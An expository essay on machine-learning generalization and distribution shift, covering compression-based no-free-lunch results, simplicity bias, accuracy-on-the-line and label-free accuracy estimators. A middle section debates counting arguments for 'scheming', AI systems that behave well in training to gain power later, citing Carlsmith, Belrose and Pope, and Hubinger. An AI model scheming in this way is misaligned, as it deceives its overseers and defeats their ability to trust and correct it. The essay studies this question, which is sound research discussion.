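A classifier for two equally common labels that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time can encode the labels in about 0.47 bits each, compared with 1 bit for writing each label down. If the classifier takes 3,000 bits to describe, it saves nothing on 1,000 labels, because its description alone is longer than the list of labels. With 10,000 labels the total is about 7,700 bits, and with a million it is about 472,000, less than half the length of the list. So any classifier that does better than guessing will compress the labels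 if the dataset is large enough, however big the classifier is.

The inequality also works in reverse. If the labels come from coin flips, they almost certainly can't be compressed, so no classifier with a short description can fit them much better than guessing would. This is the no-free-lunch theorem that Goldblum and colleagues prove. Write $D$ for the numerator of the last fraction above, which is roughly the length of the classifier's description. If the labels are drawn uniformly at random from $C$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss of every classifier, in bits per label, satisfies

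$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}}{\ln 2} \;\ge\; \log_2 C - \frac{D + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a million coin-flip labels and the 3,000-bit classifier, the loss is at least 0.997 bits per label with probability 99.9%, ignoring the constant, compared with 1 bit per label for guessing. This theorem is about the labels in the dataset, whereas Wolpert's is about unseen inputs. A large network can still memorize random labels, but its description must then be about as long as the list of labels.

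Goldblum and colleagues found that real labels, by contrast, can often be described more briefly than by listing them. They trained small networks on several tabular datasets, after balancing the classes so that no saving could come from one label being more common. To keep the descriptions short, they let training adjust only 250 to 2,000 numbers, from which a fixed recipe generated all the network's parameters. On most of the datasets, the total length, including about 2.5 kilobytes for the network program and the decoder, was well below that of the plain list of labels. Image networks also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labeled photos.

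They also compressed whole datasets without labels. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. If the reviews were uniformly random data, the probability of compressing them that far would be below $10^{-1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$. After random shuffling, the reviews compressed only to 837 megabytes and the speech to 9.69 gigabytes. Order therefore accounts for much of the regularity in the text but much less of what this program could find in the audio.

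Such probabilities refute the uniform distribution about as thoroughly as data can refute anything. But refuting it is easy, since it is only one of infinitely many distributions and nobody proposed it as a description of Amazon reviews, and doing so doesn't identify the right distribution. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the pattern holds for all datasets, because mathematics can't prove which datasets the world contains. Someone who doubts that past regularities will continue could raise the same doubt here, but an engineer has no reason to wait for it to be resolved.

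### Neural networks are biased towards simple rules

Compressible labels help a learner only if its own bias suits them. To test how general the bias of neural networks is, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per feature, and trained a convolutional network to predict the label. Convolutional networks are designed to detect local patterns that can occur anywhere in a picture. These pictures have no such patterns, because it is arbitrary which features sit side by side. The networks still did well on held-out rows.

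They explain this with a bound on the error $R(h)$ of a rule $h$ on new inputs from the training distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the error on the $n$ training examples and $K_p(h)$ is the length of the shortest program for $h$, in a language in which programs mark their own end. If 2,000 bits are enough to describe a trained network and it had 50,000 training examples, its error on new inputs exceeds its training error by at most about 12 percentage points, with 99% probability. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. For the image networks on tabular data, the bound came close to the measured test error, so a short description was enough to account for most of their success.

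The experiments with language models used GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-2, from 2019, both now many generations old. For GPT-3, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula $(2+i)\times i$, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it, and measured the probability that GPT-3 assigned to the first 30 digits. The average probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did.

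GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, which is full of patterns. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols, and measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36.

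| Model | Average complexity before training | Average complexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

With so many sequences, the gap of 0.36 between untrained models and pure chance can't be an accident, but it is tiny, and training increased it more than a hundredfold. In a separate test on sequences of ten symbols, untrained models generated the simplest sequences far more often than complex ones, and they continued simple sequences more accurately than chance. So the models have some bias before training, but nearly all of their preference for repetition in the long sequences came from the data.

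People often cite no-free-lunch theorems to argue that each problem needs a specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by combining a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, and adding a penalty for relying on the larger one. On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet alone scored 93.8%, ViT-B/16 alone 72.0%, and the combination 93.9%. On ImageNet, a much bigger photo collection, the scores were 69.8%, 81.1% and 81.1%. The combination matched the better network on both datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, below GoogLeNet's 75.2%. These results show that one learner with a soft inductive bias, such as this penalty, can suit several problems.

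### How far the argument reaches

Together, these results are a good answer to the averaging theorem. *Statistical Learning Theory (2008)*, a survey, likewise concludes that learning can succeed only if one excludes artificial cases like the patternless labelings that dominate the average.

The answer to the existence theorem is less complete. Every learner has bad targets, and as Goldblum and colleagues say, these wouldn't matter if they never came up in practice. But a target can have a very short program and still be hard for a particular network to learn. In the same paper, they note that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input and therefore can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. They cite studies in which transformers failed on simple problems with recursive structure, or learned shortcuts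 that generalized poorly.

The argument does not answer the shift theorem, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 random photos, and consider rules that label each photo "cat" or "dog" correctly except on some set of photos, where they reverse the answer. If this exception covers half of all photos, the chance that it misses all 1,000 training photos is $2^{-1000}$. Fewer than $2^{901}$ exceptions can be described in 900 bits or less, so the chance that any of them misses the whole training set is below $2^{-99}$. A rule that fits the training photos but fails on half of the new photos from the same source therefore almost certainly takes more than 900 bits to describe, so a bias toward simple rules excludes it.

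Now suppose that every training photo has a red top-left pixel and every test photo has a yellow one. The exception "if the top-left pixel is not red" applies to every test photo and no training photo, and it takes only a few bits to describe. A learner with a simplicity bias may still choose the plain rule, but that rule is now simpler by only a handful of bits instead of hundreds, and many other exceptions are about as short. Random sampling makes the boundary between training and test inputs complicated, so a rule has to be complicated to behave differently on the two sides, but under distribution shift the boundary can be simple enough for a short rule to do this.

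One of the paper's examples shows the limit in practice. If someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, the bound for choosing from a finite list says that the winner's true error exceeds its measured error by less than 2.4 percentage points, with 99% probability. (The paper prints 3.4 points, the result its formula gives for 10,000 examples.) Goldblum and colleagues use this to explain a 2019 finding by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test photos for CIFAR and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new photos, but the ranking of the best models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop probably came from small distribution shifts rather than from years of selecting models on the same test set. The calculation supports them because it implies that selection had at most a small effect. It can't predict the size of the drop, since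 it assumes there is no shift.

### The same dispute about the goals of AI systems

A similar argument in AI safety involves counting goals instead of labelings. An AI system is *scheming* if it behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a counting argument for expecting training to produce schemers. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it pursue that goal later. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

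Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways a model could end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training avoids them all.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on unseen inputs, but a network that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on them. By the parody's logic, there are "more" memorizing networks, so training should produce one. People once drew roughly this conclusion about networks with more parameters than training examples, and it was wrong.

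Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. Counting numbers from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$, or about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$, ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trains on 992 problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of the assignments get all of them right. The fraction of these that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope to compute with standard software, but a rough estimate by hand is one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Networks trained on the 992 problems nevertheless generalize to new ones.

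This is true even though networks can represent bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on held-out data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training of the same family of networks reached 98.5%. The bad solutions often had parameters close to those of the good one, but ordinary training didn't end up at them.

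Belrose and Pope attribute the error in both counting arguments to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give all possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. This rule gives different answers depending on how one describes the possibilities, as it did with the oatmeal. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

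#### What to count instead

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger accepts that counting functions wrongly predicts memorization. He concludes that one should count parameter settings instead, because training adjusts a network's parameters and a great many settings can compute the same function. In his example, a straight line through some data points is only one function, but a huge number of programs compute it, because one can always add comments and other code that does nothing.

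Suppose a program has exactly 1,000 bits. If the straight line needs 100 of them, the other 900 can take any value, so $2^{900}$ programs compute the line. If a table of the training data needs 600 bits, the remaining 400 determine the answers on all other inputs, so $2^{400}$ programs memorize the data, and they compute up to $2^{400}$ different functions. Someone who counts functions will therefore expect memorization by a factor of up to $2^{400}$, while someone who counts programs will expect the line by a factor of $2^{500}$. Counting programs amounts to a simplicity bias, because each bit a rule doesn't need doubles the number of programs that compute it.

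Some evidence suggests that real networks are similar in this respect. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalized well even when trained by unusual methods, one of which used no gradients. They attribute good generalization mainly to the network's design, which makes solutions that generalize take up more of the space of parameter settings. If they are right, counting parameter settings would correctly predict generalization, and the parody doesn't refute counting arguments in general.

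The new count can favour either schemers or systems with the intended goal. Suppose a system has general machinery for planning and a 50-bit slot that holds its goal. If one setting of the slot is the intended goal, and every other setting leads to scheming and so to the same good behaviour in training, the schemers outnumber the intended system by about $10^{15}$ to 1. Training leaves the bits in the slot free to vary, whereas it fixed the memorized answers to training problems. A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope makes a similar argument, but only for systems already capable of long-term planning and deception.

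Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such slots. Machinery that can serve any goal has to include information the current goal doesn't need, and networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. A system without a slot might need fewer bits, in which case the count would favour it. Deception also takes extra computation, since a schemer has to track both the truth and its cover story. Carlsmith himself thinks this extra reasoning probably matters more than any savings from a simpler goal.

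Nobody has done the relevant count. Hubinger would be happy to count the parameter settings of real networks, but says researchers don't understand them well enough to do so effectively. He instead reasons with simpler stand-ins such as programs or circuits, and Belrose objects that neural networks are too different for the results to carry over. Their method of counting is valid, but they don't agree on which numbers to put into it.

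#### What the parody leaves standing

Carlsmith's own reply concerns what to believe when we know little about training. Suppose Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and he ate out on Saturday. With no other information, it seems reasonable to think there is a substantial probability that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob played golf last week. If we had guessed his activity by counting venues, we would have wrongly favoured the cinema. Carlsmith doesn't think this one failure should change our estimate about the restaurant much.

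Carlsmith thinks it was similarly reasonable to give memorization a substantial probability before anyone had seen how networks behave. The discovery that they generalize bears on scheming only if the property that makes training avoid memorization also makes it avoid scheming. He asks what this property could be. It can't just be consistency between training and test inputs, because a schemer may pursue the same goal throughout. If it is simplicity, we need to know whether schemers are simpler, which the program count left open. He adds that any good evidence about which systems training favours should quickly outweigh a counting argument.

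The restaurant example works partly because restaurants are a natural thing to count, whereas there is no agreed list of possible AI goals. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author makes this objection with an example from biology. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small share would give it legs. A count would predict that intelligent animals almost never have legs, but evolution readily produces ones that do. The author still grants that counting provides some evidence, but says it should carry less weight when the count has less to do with how developers train these systems. Another commenter replies that friendly goals make up a tiny share under almost any description of the possibilities, unless someone builds them into the description.

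The parody shows that it is a mistake to predict what training produces by counting functions and treating them as equally likely. Using the averaging theorem to predict that learning will fail is the same mistake. This defeats the strict counting argument if that argument is about functions, but it doesn't show which goals training favours. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but rejecting an argument for a high probability isn't enough to establish a low one. Their estimate depends on separate claims about the biases of networks, which their essay covers only briefly. One is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

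Another of Belrose and Pope's examples, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies, involves distribution shift. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at, and that evolution and training only need to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to encounter. But training can select only for behaviour in situations that occur during training. If the frog moves to a pond with many black dots that aren't flies, it matters a great deal whether it snaps only at flies or at any black dot, and its behaviour at the old pond fits both rules. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which learned patterns of behaviour become more influential in out-of-distribution situations.

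## How regular measured shifts are

A bias towards simple rules doesn't protect a learner when a simple rule can separate the training inputs from the test inputs. Anyone who calls the shift theorem vacuous therefore has to show that real shifts rarely take this form. Researchers have looked for evidence by testing many models on familiar and shifted data and comparing the scores.

### Accuracy on the line

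Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. In one experiment, they trained models on the small photos of CIFAR-10. They then measured each model's accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 photos and on CIFAR-10.2, a new set that other researchers had collected by much the same procedure. When they plotted one score against the other, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

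The axes of this plot use the *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line has a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) = a\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b.$$

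The table gives some of the fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, re-collected photos | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The usual test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, re-collected photos | 219 | 0.996 |
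| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained networks | Photos from new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, networks trained from scratch | Photos from new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected set. On that line, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar photos gets about 80.6% on the new ones, and a model with 95% gets about 87.9%. Every model loses accuracy, but the loss is predictable. Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. Pretrained models sometimes lie off the line. An engineer who knows that a shift has such a line can therefore choose the best model for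 the new data by comparing models' accuracy on the old data.

The line doesn't predict how large the drop will be under a new shift, because each shift has its own values of $a$ and $b$. Finding them requires labeling data from that shift and testing several models on it.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why lines appear. Each of two labels has a bell-curve cloud of inputs in $d$ dimensions, with spread $\sigma$ and centres at opposite points. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and then moves the centres by $\beta$ along a random direction. If a linear classifier doesn't depend on that direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

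$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_P$ and $\mathrm{acc}_Q$ are its accuracies on the training and test distributions. Take $d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the training distribution then gets 81.5% on the test distribution, give or take a fifth of a percentage point, with 99% probability. An adversary who knew the classifier and chose the worst direction could push it down to 65.4%. The difference is so large because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand.

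The model also predicts that a line should hold if the shifted inputs vary in the same pattern as the originals, up to scale, and should disappear if the pattern changes. An experiment with CIFAR-10 models supports this. Plain random noise changes the pattern, and when it was added to the test photos, a line fit the results poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the added noise had the same covariance as the photos, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

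This is a good reply to anyone who expects shifts to be adversarial, but a shift can hurt a classifier systematically without an adversary. If many models learn the same spurious feature from the same training data, a shift that makes this feature unreliable hurts all of them, and the direction of the shift is not independent of what the models learned.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels for the shifted data. Two models *agree* on an input if they give the same answer, whether or not it is right. Across more than 20 benchmarks, agreement between pairs of neural networks followed a line whenever accuracy did, and only then. The two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

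The simplest version of their method has four steps:

1. Take several networks trained for the same task, and measure how often each pair agrees on familiar inputs and on shifted ones.
2. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line through them. If the fit is poor, distrust the result.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on labeled familiar data.
4. Read its accuracy on the shifted data off the line fitted in step 2.

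The published fits for CIFAR-10.1 can be compared for a network with 95% accuracy on familiar photos: the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the shifted data, and the true accuracy line gives 87.9%. The two slopes differ more for CIFAR-10.2, where the figures are 87.6% and 83.6%. A refined version of the method also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the shifted data. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points for satellite images and 5.5 points for tissue slides from a new hospital. The slides had no good agreement line, so step 2 would have given a warning.

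The method needs no labels because it assumes that shifts affect agreement and accuracy alike. Nobody has derived this assumption from first principles, and it seems specific to neural networks. Random forests and other classical methods often have an agreement line too, but its slope and intercept don't match those of their accuracy line. The assumption would also fail if all the networks made the same mistakes. In the red-pixel example, networks that had all learned the reversed rule would agree about yellow photos as often as about red ones, so the agreement line would look perfect even though every predicted accuracy would be wrong.

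The threshold method of Garg and colleagues needs only one model. It sets a confidence threshold on held-out training data, then estimates the number of errors on new data by counting the inputs whose confidence falls below that threshold. It assumes that the two numbers still match on the new data. The inputs below the threshold needn't be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as there are as many errors above the threshold as correct answers below it.

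Garg and colleagues analyse a toy classifier in which this works even though the classifier relies on a spurious feature. Suppose a core feature gives 1 to 5 units of evidence for the right answer, all amounts equally likely, and a spurious feature adds 3 units for either the right or the wrong answer. The classifier adds these up, and its confidence is the size of the total, ignoring the sign. When the spurious feature is misleading, the total lies between −2 and 2, and the classifier is wrong half the time. Otherwise the total is at least 4 and the classifier is right. If the feature misleads in 10% of training cases, the error rate is 5%, and 5% of cases also fall below a confidence threshold of 1 unit. If the feature then misleads in 60% of new cases, the error rate and the share below the threshold both rise to 30%, so that share still gives an exact estimate of the error rate.

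Now suppose the core feature also weakens to only 1 to 3 units. The classifier then gets every misleading case wrong, so its error rate is 60%. Only half of those cases fall below the threshold, so the estimate stays at 30%. Garg and colleagues point out this kind of bias themselves.

Errors in their experiments were also larger when a class contained subgroups that were absent from training, such as new breeds in a class of dogs. On four benchmarks built from ImageNet, the estimate was off by an average of 4 to 10 percentage points for familiar subgroups and 7 to 18 points for new ones.

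### A bound under one stated condition

An estimate can be accurate on average and still be too optimistic in the case that matters. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper bound on the error. As in Zhao's equation, they need the gap $\Delta$ between the two errors, which is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the true labels on test inputs minus the same rate on training inputs.

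The true labels of the test inputs are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace them with the answers of a second classifier, the *critic*. They train the critic to agree with the first classifier on training inputs and to disagree with it on test inputs. The bound needs one condition, that the critic's gap is at least as large as the true one. Write $D_P(h,h')$ and $D_Q(h,h')$ for the measured shares of training and test inputs on which classifier $h$ and critic $h'$ disagree. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

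$$R_Q(h) \le \hat R_P(h) + D_Q(h,h') - D_P(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}},$$

where $\hat R_P(h)$ is the measured error on the training distribution and $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of training and test inputs used for the measurements. Suppose that the measured error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 5% of the training inputs and 30% of the test inputs. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 1\%$, the last term is 3.4 points, so the error is at most 36.4%. With only 68 test inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in the experiments, the last term alone would be almost 19 points.

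Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, using linear critics, which can only draw straight boundaries between the first classifier's outputs. Excluding one family of training methods, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of cases. The threshold method, which Garg and colleagues never presented as a bound, predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 30% of cases. But the bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the threshold method.

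Rosenfeld and Garg say that the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so it is a strong assumption. Its advantage is that people can judge whether it is plausible. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody chooses the true labels to defeat a particular classifier, because test accuracy would then be exactly 0%. If no simple critic can find a large gap, one could exist only if the true labels followed a surprisingly complicated rule.

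In the red pixel example, the bound depends heavily on the choice of critics. Suppose a classifier has learned "cat or dog" and the critic can use both that answer and the pixel's colour. A linear critic can agree with the classifier on red photos and label every yellow photo a cat, which makes it disagree on half of the test photos. It can't keep both answers on red photos and reverse both on yellow ones, because that rule is an exclusive "or", which isn't linear. The bound is therefore about 50%, which is a reasonable warning, but the error would be 100% if the reversed rule were true. If the critic can't use the pixel's colour, it can't find any gap, and the bound gives no warning.

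Something like this happened with the training methods left out above, for which the bound held in only 75% of cases. These methods train a network to represent training and test inputs so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart, which also leaves the critic few differences to exploit.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the training objective Rosenfeld and Garg use to find the critic doesn't always lead to the one with the largest gap, even with unlimited data, so the bound can come out too low. Their replacement objective gave a larger gap in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

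### Where the patterns break

The clearest exception to accuracy on the line is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue slides, where the test slides come from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue, an ordinary difference that nobody designed to fool the models.

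Baek and colleagues mention studies in which the correlation was negative: models that scored better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. A spurious feature, or shortcut, can easily cause this. Suppose a core feature gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, and a shortcut gives it 90% of the time in training. The more inputs a model decides by the shortcut, the better it does on familiar data. The table shows how three models would do under two shifts.

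| Share of inputs decided by the shortcut | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if the shortcut is right 85% of the time | Accuracy if the shortcut is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 65% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 50% |

Under the milder shift, the three models lie on a rising line, and the one that relies entirely on the shortcut scores highest on both distributions. Models can therefore lie on a rising line even when some of them rely heavily on a spurious feature, as long as that feature still helps under the shift. Such a benchmark can't show whether a model would still perform well under a shift that breaks the shortcut, and choosing the model with the best score may make that failure worse.

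Accuracy estimators have trouble with the same kind of shift. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its estimates had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the models' true accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 photos with artificial corruptions, but none were effective on the wildlife photos from new camera locations.

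The table compares the threshold method, the agreement method and Confidence Optimal Transport, a third method for estimating accuracy. In the last three datasets, the test set is a subgroup for which a feature that usually predicts the label is misleading.

| Dataset and shift | Threshold | Agreement | Confidence Optimal Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
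| ImageNet, re-collected photos | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| Waterbirds, photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 |
| Celebrity photos, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident about these subgroups. In the celebrity photos, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. To test this explanation, they ran five of the methods on single classes of another dataset, where there was no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation for each class was between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation, although the two kinds of dataset also differ in other ways.

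The almost perfectly reversed rankings in the last column are probably also due to the method's assumption that the mix of labels stays the same. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates a model's error as the distance between its outputs on new inputs and the mix of labels in the training distribution. The method did extremely well in the paper's experiments, but these used only artificially corrupted photos, for which the assumption holds.

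Every bird in the waterbird test set is a waterbird. Suppose a quarter of the training birds were. A model that confidently calls a quarter of the test birds waterbirds matches the training mix, so its estimated error is 0%, though it is wrong about 75% of them. A model that gets every bird right has an estimated error of 75%. The more accurate model gets the higher estimated error, even though it isn't overconfident. Yu and colleagues didn't include this method in their test on single classes.

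Whether a shift is artificial or natural doesn't fully predict these failures. NICO++ consists of photos with different natural backgrounds, and nine of the ten methods were effective on it. Yu and colleagues think this is because its shifts mostly change the inputs and affect the relation between inputs and labels less. As in the clinic example, unlabeled data can't show whether a new shift is of that kind.

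### Causal features and specialized training

Causal relations should be more stable than other correlations, so *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether models do better on shifted data when they use only features that cause the outcome. According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of 16 tabular datasets into causes of the outcome, arguable causes, effects and others. Models that used all the features did better than models restricted to causes, on both familiar and shifted data.

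This fits accuracy on the line, since extra features raise accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rises with it. The extra features may still be unstable. A model that uses all the features can lose more accuracy under a shift than a causal model and still be more accurate on the shifted data, because it was more accurate to begin with.

Reddy and colleagues explain the result by *hidden confounding*, where something unmeasured affects both the features and the outcome. Suppose a household's hardship equals twice the local price level minus its income. Three cities have price levels of 10, 20 and 30, and in each the average income equals the price level. Within a city, richer households have less hardship. But average hardship is also 10, 20 and 30, so a model trained only on income, using pooled data from the three cities, learns that hardship rises with income. In a fourth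 city, where the price level and average income are both 40, it predicts average hardship correctly but ranks the households in the wrong order.

The price of a cinema ticket tracks the local price level but doesn't cause hardship, so a model restricted to causal features would leave it out. A model that also uses the ticket price can learn the correct formula and apply it in the fourth city. In a simulation with a similar reversal, Reddy and colleagues found that three methods designed for distribution shift learned the wrong direction, as standard training did. They found that adding a feature informative about the hidden variable helped.

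The cinema ticket is useful only as long as its price tracks the general price level, though. If the fourth city subsidizes cinemas and its ticket prices correspond to a price level of 20, the model that uses them predicts an average hardship of 0 instead of 40. The model that uses only income still gets the average right. Whether the extra feature helps therefore depends on which relation changes. In the 16 datasets of Nastl and Hardt, the extra features evidently stayed useful enough.

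Specialized training methods for domain generalization have a similar record. The usual reference is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Yu and colleagues still cited it in 2025 for the claim that no current method has shown a significant improvement over standard training. Reddy and colleagues say, more cautiously, that standard training is often competitive if researchers select models carefully. Many specialized methods look for relations that are the same in all training domains. If a hidden variable changes every measured relation between domains, there may be no such relation to find, and ignoring those differences can discard useful information.

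### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

How broadly these results apply depends on where the shifts came from. A program can add fog to a million photos without changing their labels, so this kind of shift takes almost no effort to produce. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier studies of accuracy estimators used artificial corruptions more than any other kind of shift, and these are among the shifts on which the estimators do best.

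Some benchmarks err in the other direction. ImageNet-A contains only photos that a leading model of the time had got wrong. For the three datasets with misleading subgroups, Yu and colleagues chose the subgroup known to be hardest, which left 180 test images for the celebrity photos. The failures on these datasets are real, but they are weak evidence of how often an engineer will run into one. None of these collections is a random sample of the situations in which people use models, so the share of benchmarks with a good line isn't an estimate of the share of real shifts that have one.

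Because measuring accuracy requires labels, benchmarks are also limited to inputs whose correct answer is one the model can give. ObjectNet, a set of photos taken from unusual angles, has 313 categories, but Yu and colleagues could use only the 113 that also occur in ImageNet. Of their 29 datasets, 27 consist of images and two of text, and in all of them the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. A classifier in use can still be given a photo of an object from one of the other 200 categories, and any label it chooses will be wrong.

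## What pretraining on broad data changes

Accuracy on the line describes models trained on much the same data. Some pretrained models do far better on shifted data than the line predicts, which is the best reason to think broad pretraining has made the impossibility theorems irrelevant in practice. Whether it has depends on why these models do better.

### Accuracy above the line

*Effective robustness* is the amount by which a model beats the line. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts for a model with accuracy $x$ on familiar data. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

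$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)).$$

On the CIFAR-10.1 trend line, for example, a model that scores 90% on familiar photos is predicted to score 80.6% on the new ones. If it scores 85% instead, its effective robustness is 4.4 points. A model whose predicted accuracy is very low can beat that prediction and still be wrong most of the time.

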